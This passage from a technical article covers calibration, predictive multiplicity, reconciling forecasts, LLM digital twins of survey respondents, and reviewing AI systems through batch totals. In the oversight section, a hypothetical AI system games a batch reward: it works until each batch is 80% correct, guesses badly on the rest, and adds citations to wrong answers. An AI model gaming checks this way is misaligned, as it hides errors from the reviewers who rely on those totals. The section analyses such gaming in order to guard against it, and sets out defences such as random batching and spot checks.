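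In online experiments on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, MCGrad was significantly better for 24. In a comparison on 120 other models, it improved the log loss for 89% and the calibration error for 86%. In the worst tenth of cases, the calibration error rose by about 8% or more. Tax and colleagues inspected some of the failures and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations.

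On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 1% for the 2018 algorithm, when the test covered a large set of automatically generated groups. With a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the 2018 algorithm by 36%. Some of MCGrad's advantage probably comes from adding a more flexible model to a simple one. Even so, the production results are good evidence that MCGrad is useful when labels are plentiful. Hansen and colleagues' results suggest that isotonic regression is worth trying first when there is less data.

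### One outcome per person

All these checks compare averages. If a thousand patients have identical records and a program gives each a 70% chance of survival, about 700 should survive. But if the records include a full genome and medical history, each one is unique and has only one outcome, so a patient's survival is compatible with both a 90% and a 40% chance.

Grouping patients makes it possible to test predictions, but only their average over each group. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which half of all people are certain to have a positive outcome and the rest are certain not to. If no efficient method can tell the two halves apart, a predictor that gives everyone 0.5 passes every efficient test at the no-access and sample-access levels, although it is wrong by 0.5 for every person. It is also impossible to tell from observed outcomes whether they were random or certain from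 the start. Two predictors can therefore pass the same group checks while giving the same patient very different probabilities.

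## Models that match the totals and get individual cases wrong

A check on group averages limits how many individual cases a model can get wrong, but the limit can be very loose.

### How wrong a matching classifier can be

Suppose a classifier answers yes or no for every case, and its number of yeses equals the true number of positives. If p is the share of positives, the earlier bound for nearly pure bags limits its error rate to twice the share of the rarer label:

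2 min(p, 1 − p).

When 70% of cases are positive (p = 0.7), a classifier that matches this proportion can have an error rate as high as 60%. Among 100 cases, the worst such classifier answers yes for all 30 negatives and 40 of the 70 positives, so only those 40 answers are right. Answering yes for 70 randomly chosen cases gives an error rate of 42% on average. Answering yes for everyone overestimates the proportion of positives by 30 percentage points, but its error rate is only 30%.

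Totals for smaller groups can lower the limit. If the classifier matches the total in every group, the overall limit is the average of the groups' limits, weighted by group size. The table shows a population with 70% positives split into two halves.

| Positives in each half | Limit in each half | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| 90% and 50% | 20% and 100% | 60% |
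| 95% and 45% | 10% and 90% | 50% |
| 100% and 40% | 0% and 80% | 40% |

Splitting into groups with 90% and 50% positives shows where the errors can be but doesn't reduce their maximum number. The maximum error rate is twice that of a rule that gives each case its group's majority label, so a split lowers it only by making that rule more accurate. This happens only if positives are the majority in some groups and the minority in others.

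### Equally good models that disagree

Two models that are each 70% accurate can disagree on up to 60% of yes-or-no cases, even when both predict the correct total of positives. If 70 of 100 cases are positive, a model that misses 15 positives and wrongly flags 15 negatives still predicts 70 positives. Two such models disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on 60 cases if their errors never overlap.

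*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as conflicting predictions from models that perform almost equally well. It proves that if the best model has error rate e, any model with an error rate of at most e + ε disagrees with it on at most a fraction 2e + ε of cases. It illustrates the problem with 100 cases, two yes-or-no features and four linear classifiers.

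| Features present | Positives | Negatives | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 25 | no | no | no | yes |
| Second only | 25 | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First only | 25 | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both | 0 | 25 | yes | no | no | no |

Each classifier is wrong on 25 cases, and no linear classifier does better. Any two of these four disagree on 50 cases, and for every case, at least one classifier flags it and at least one does not. Requiring a classifier to match the total would increase the number of errors. Half of the cases are positive, but A and D flag 75 and B and C flag 25, so none of them matches the total. A linear classifier that flags exactly 50 is wrong on half of all cases.

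The same thing happens with real data. Marx and colleagues fitted the best linear classifier to records of 5,380 people from the COMPAS dataset, to predict whether they would be arrested again. Its error rate was 32.7%, and another linear classifier with an error rate at most one point higher gave 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within that margin gave a different prediction from the best one. Across eight datasets of this kind, this share ranged from 4% to 53%. In one of them, on rearrest for violent crime, it was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people.

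Later work has found the same arbitrariness in medicine. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that the prediction for some patients depends on the random seed used in training, and that predictions can conflict more when the models are less accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) measures how stable each person's prediction is across a set of nearly equally good models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes using such measures to assess performance on individuals under the EU's AI Act, and notes that even calibrated models can give conflicting predictions.

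All of these models trained on individual labels. Totals contain less information than the labels, so they can only leave more models in contention.

### Reconciling two forecasts

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that people who accept the same data do not have to live with such conflicts, because a disagreement between two models shows where to look for mistakes. Their procedure starts from two models that predict probabilities, a gap ε that counts as a disagreement, and a share α of cases on which disagreement is tolerable:

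1. Find the cases where the predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of all cases.
2. Divide these cases into those where the first model's prediction is higher and those where the second model's is higher.
3. In each group, compare the actual share of positives with each model's average prediction. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off by more than ε/2.
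4. Pick the model and group for which the group's size times the squared gap is largest, and shift that model's predictions in the group by the gap, rounded to a grid.
5. Return to the first step.

Step 4 makes the same kind of correction as multicalibration, and each correction lowers the model's square loss, so the procedure must end.

In the example with four classifiers, A and D disagree on the cases with neither feature and on those with both. None of these cases is positive. The procedure therefore changes A's prediction to 0 for cases with both features and D's prediction to 0 for cases with neither. Both models then classify all 100 cases correctly. The corrected rule is not linear, which fits Roth and colleagues' explanation that multiplicity comes from restricting the class of models.

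A and B disagree on the 50 cases that have the first feature, where A predicts yes and B predicts no. Half of these cases are positive, so the procedure moves both models' predictions to 0.5. The models now agree everywhere, and the square loss of each falls from 0.25 to 0.125, but 0.5 is far from the truth for all 50 cases. Roth and colleagues state the general point as "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". A third model that treats these cases differently could lead to new disagreement.

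In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for five standard datasets, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. It always ended within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. The disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and accuracy improved. With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which the procedure pairs them. On one dataset, the final square loss was 0.146 for one order and 0.155 for another.

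Like the multicalibration repair, the procedure needs only new group counts, not individual labels. For the few cases still in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest a panel of experts, or using whichever forecast is better for the person.

### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate survey respondents. A *digital twin* is a model that receives a real person's earlier answers and predicts how that person would answer further questions. Researchers can then compare the simulated answers with both the population average and the same individuals' actual answers.

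*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin was given its person's answers to more than 500 questions. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation across people measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

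| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniformly random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% that a model reaches with no information about the person. The averages were not very accurate either, missing the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, about as much as the average of a sample of ten people would.

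Agents that Park and colleagues built from long interviews did much better in a 2024 study, matching people's answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own on a retest. But the high correlations in that study are computed across questions for each person, so a model can score well by predicting which statements most people agree with.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examine group effects and individual answers separately in 12 experiments where people saw one of two versions of a question. In a framing experiment, the twins roughly reproduced the group effect: the version changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But within each version, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments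 was 0.028. Shuffling the twins' answers among people who saw the same version would leave the group effect unchanged, and in the framing experiment it would barely change the correlation with individuals' answers.

Individual predictions can also be useful when the group effect is wrong. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' group effect had the wrong sign.

A researcher can remove the bias in the twins' average by collecting real answers from a small sample and adding the average difference between real and predicted answers to the mean of the twins' predictions. The result is more precise than the sample's own average only if the twins' predictions correlate with individuals' real answers. With a correlation of ρ, the variance falls by at most a fraction ρ². The effective sample size would grow by no more than about 7% even in the best of the 12 experiments,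 and not at all in the framing experiment.

These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a question about how political parties see each other. The newer models were better in some respects but did not reliably reduce the number of people a study needs.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested models released up to October 2026 on a workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Fourteen of the models were *decision models*, which return a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of text. Averaged over people, these probabilities were much closer to the real distribution of answers than single rounded answers were. But all 14 models predicted each person's answers worse than the answer frequencies of other respondents did.

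Some of the error comes from the limited information the models received. They were given 11 facts about each person, such as age, job and sector, and a regression trained on real employees with the same kind of facts improved on the answer frequencies by only 1%. If η(x) is nearly the same for everyone, no method can tell people apart. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) similarly finds that a little human data can remove the bias from population estimates, but individual answers remain hard to predict because the model cannot distinguish people with identical profiles.

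### Reviewing an AI system by its totals

Suppose a reviewer cannot verify any single answer from an AI system but has a reliable total for a batch of answers. The type of total determines what the reviewer can conclude from it.

- With the *number of correct answers*, errors cannot cancel. A higher total means more right answers, and a perfect total settles every answer in the batch.
- With a *sum that must balance*, they can. If the system records 1,000 payments and the books match the bank balance, two entries that are off by $500 in opposite directions leave no trace.
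- With an *outcome for the whole batch*, such as the profit from a day's trades, one large success can hide many mistakes.

Even if the reviewer knows how many answers in a batch are correct, they don't know which ones are wrong. Learning which kinds of answers to trust is an LLP problem, in which the label is whether the answer is correct and the features might include the topic and whether the answer cites a source. For the theory to apply, one of the earlier conditions must hold. If the batches are random, each answer and its correctness must be drawn independently of the others, as Ma and colleagues assume. If the batches are grouped by something such as client, something must stay the same across them. For example, answers that cite a source might be equally reliable for every client, while the share of such answers varies.

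Training the system on the check can break these conditions. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers in 20 random batches of 50, and a batch earns a reward if at least 40 answers are correct. A system that sees the whole batch could learn to work until 40 answers are right and then guess badly on the rest, making every batch exactly 80% correct. Suppose also that half of the answers cite a source, and that 95% of those are correct, compared with 65% of the others. The corrected label for random bags is 50 × 0.8 − 49 × 0.8 = 0.8 for every answer, so the two kinds look equally reliable. The method relies on chance differences between batches, which the system has removed by making up for errors in some answers with extra work on others.

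The reviewer can prevent this by assigning answers to batches at random after the system has finished all of them. That isn't possible when the batch is fixed in advance, as with a set of accounts. Random assignment also doesn't help if training changes what the features mean. If batches with many citations scored well in the past, the system may learn to add citations to wrong answers, and a rule the reviewer learned from older batches would stop working.

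### Training language models on batch-level feedback

Little published work trains language models with totals for batches of different questions. The closest method is *set reinforcement learning*, which gives one reward to a set of answers. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced it to encourage exploration, and *Poly-EPO* (2026) applies it to reasoning models. In both papers, all the answers in a set are to the same prompt, and the developers can compute the reward for any set.

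*SPIRAL* (2026) uses that freedom to assign credit to single answers. It samples many answers and scores many overlapping subsets of them. A subset's advantage is how much its score exceeds a baseline, and each answer's credit is the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. The identity for random bags similarly isolates one member's contribution by averaging over many groups. A reviewer with only one total per batch can't average this way because there are no overlapping subsets.

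More commonly, developers avoid training on group-level scores. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) evaluates models with an F1 score over a whole set of medical records, but trains them on an F1 score for each response because the training method has to compare individual responses.

*Evolution strategies* can train a model directly on a total. They make many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, give each copy one overall score, and move the weights toward the changes in the copies that scored best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied this to models with billions of parameters, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that an earlier study needed only 30 copies per step. The score could be a batch total that can't be broken down by case. Training would then favor whatever raises the total, including errors that cancel out if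 the total allows them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on how human oversight could keep pace with AI systems that produce research code and experiments in bulk.

### What forty verified answers add

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, the reviewer might be able to verify 40 at some expense. Verifying 20 answers with a source and 20 without would estimate the gap between 95% and 65% accuracy with a standard error of about 12 points, which is usually enough to notice a 30-point gap. The 20 batch totals show no gap if the system has evened them out. Even if the batches were random, an estimate from their totals would have a standard error of about 17 points because, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues showed, a random batch is only about as informative as one verified answer.

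Verified answers are even more useful when combined with the total. Suppose a separate monitoring program flags 200 of the 1,000 answers as wrong. That total is correct, but by the limit above, the monitor could still misjudge as many as 400 answers. The reviewer verifies 40 randomly chosen flagged answers and finds that only 10 are wrong. This suggests that about 50 of the 200 flags are correct and 150 are false alarms. Since 200 answers are wrong in total, the monitor must also have missed about 150 wrong answers.

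The monitor's error rate is therefore about 30%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Flagging 200 answers at random would give an error rate of 32%, so the monitor is nearly useless. Without the total, the reviewer would need to check about 260 randomly chosen answers to estimate the error rate this precisely.

When individual answers are too hard for any one expert to verify, weaker checks may still help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from a few ordinary labels and many *complementary labels*, each of which only rules out one possible answer.

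Checking a few dozen answers can also catch errors that cancel out in the totals, as long as the system cannot predict which answers the reviewer will check. If 5% of the 1,000 payments are wrong but the books balance, 40 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 34%. Even if all 40 payments are right, an error rate of up to about 7% is still plausible.
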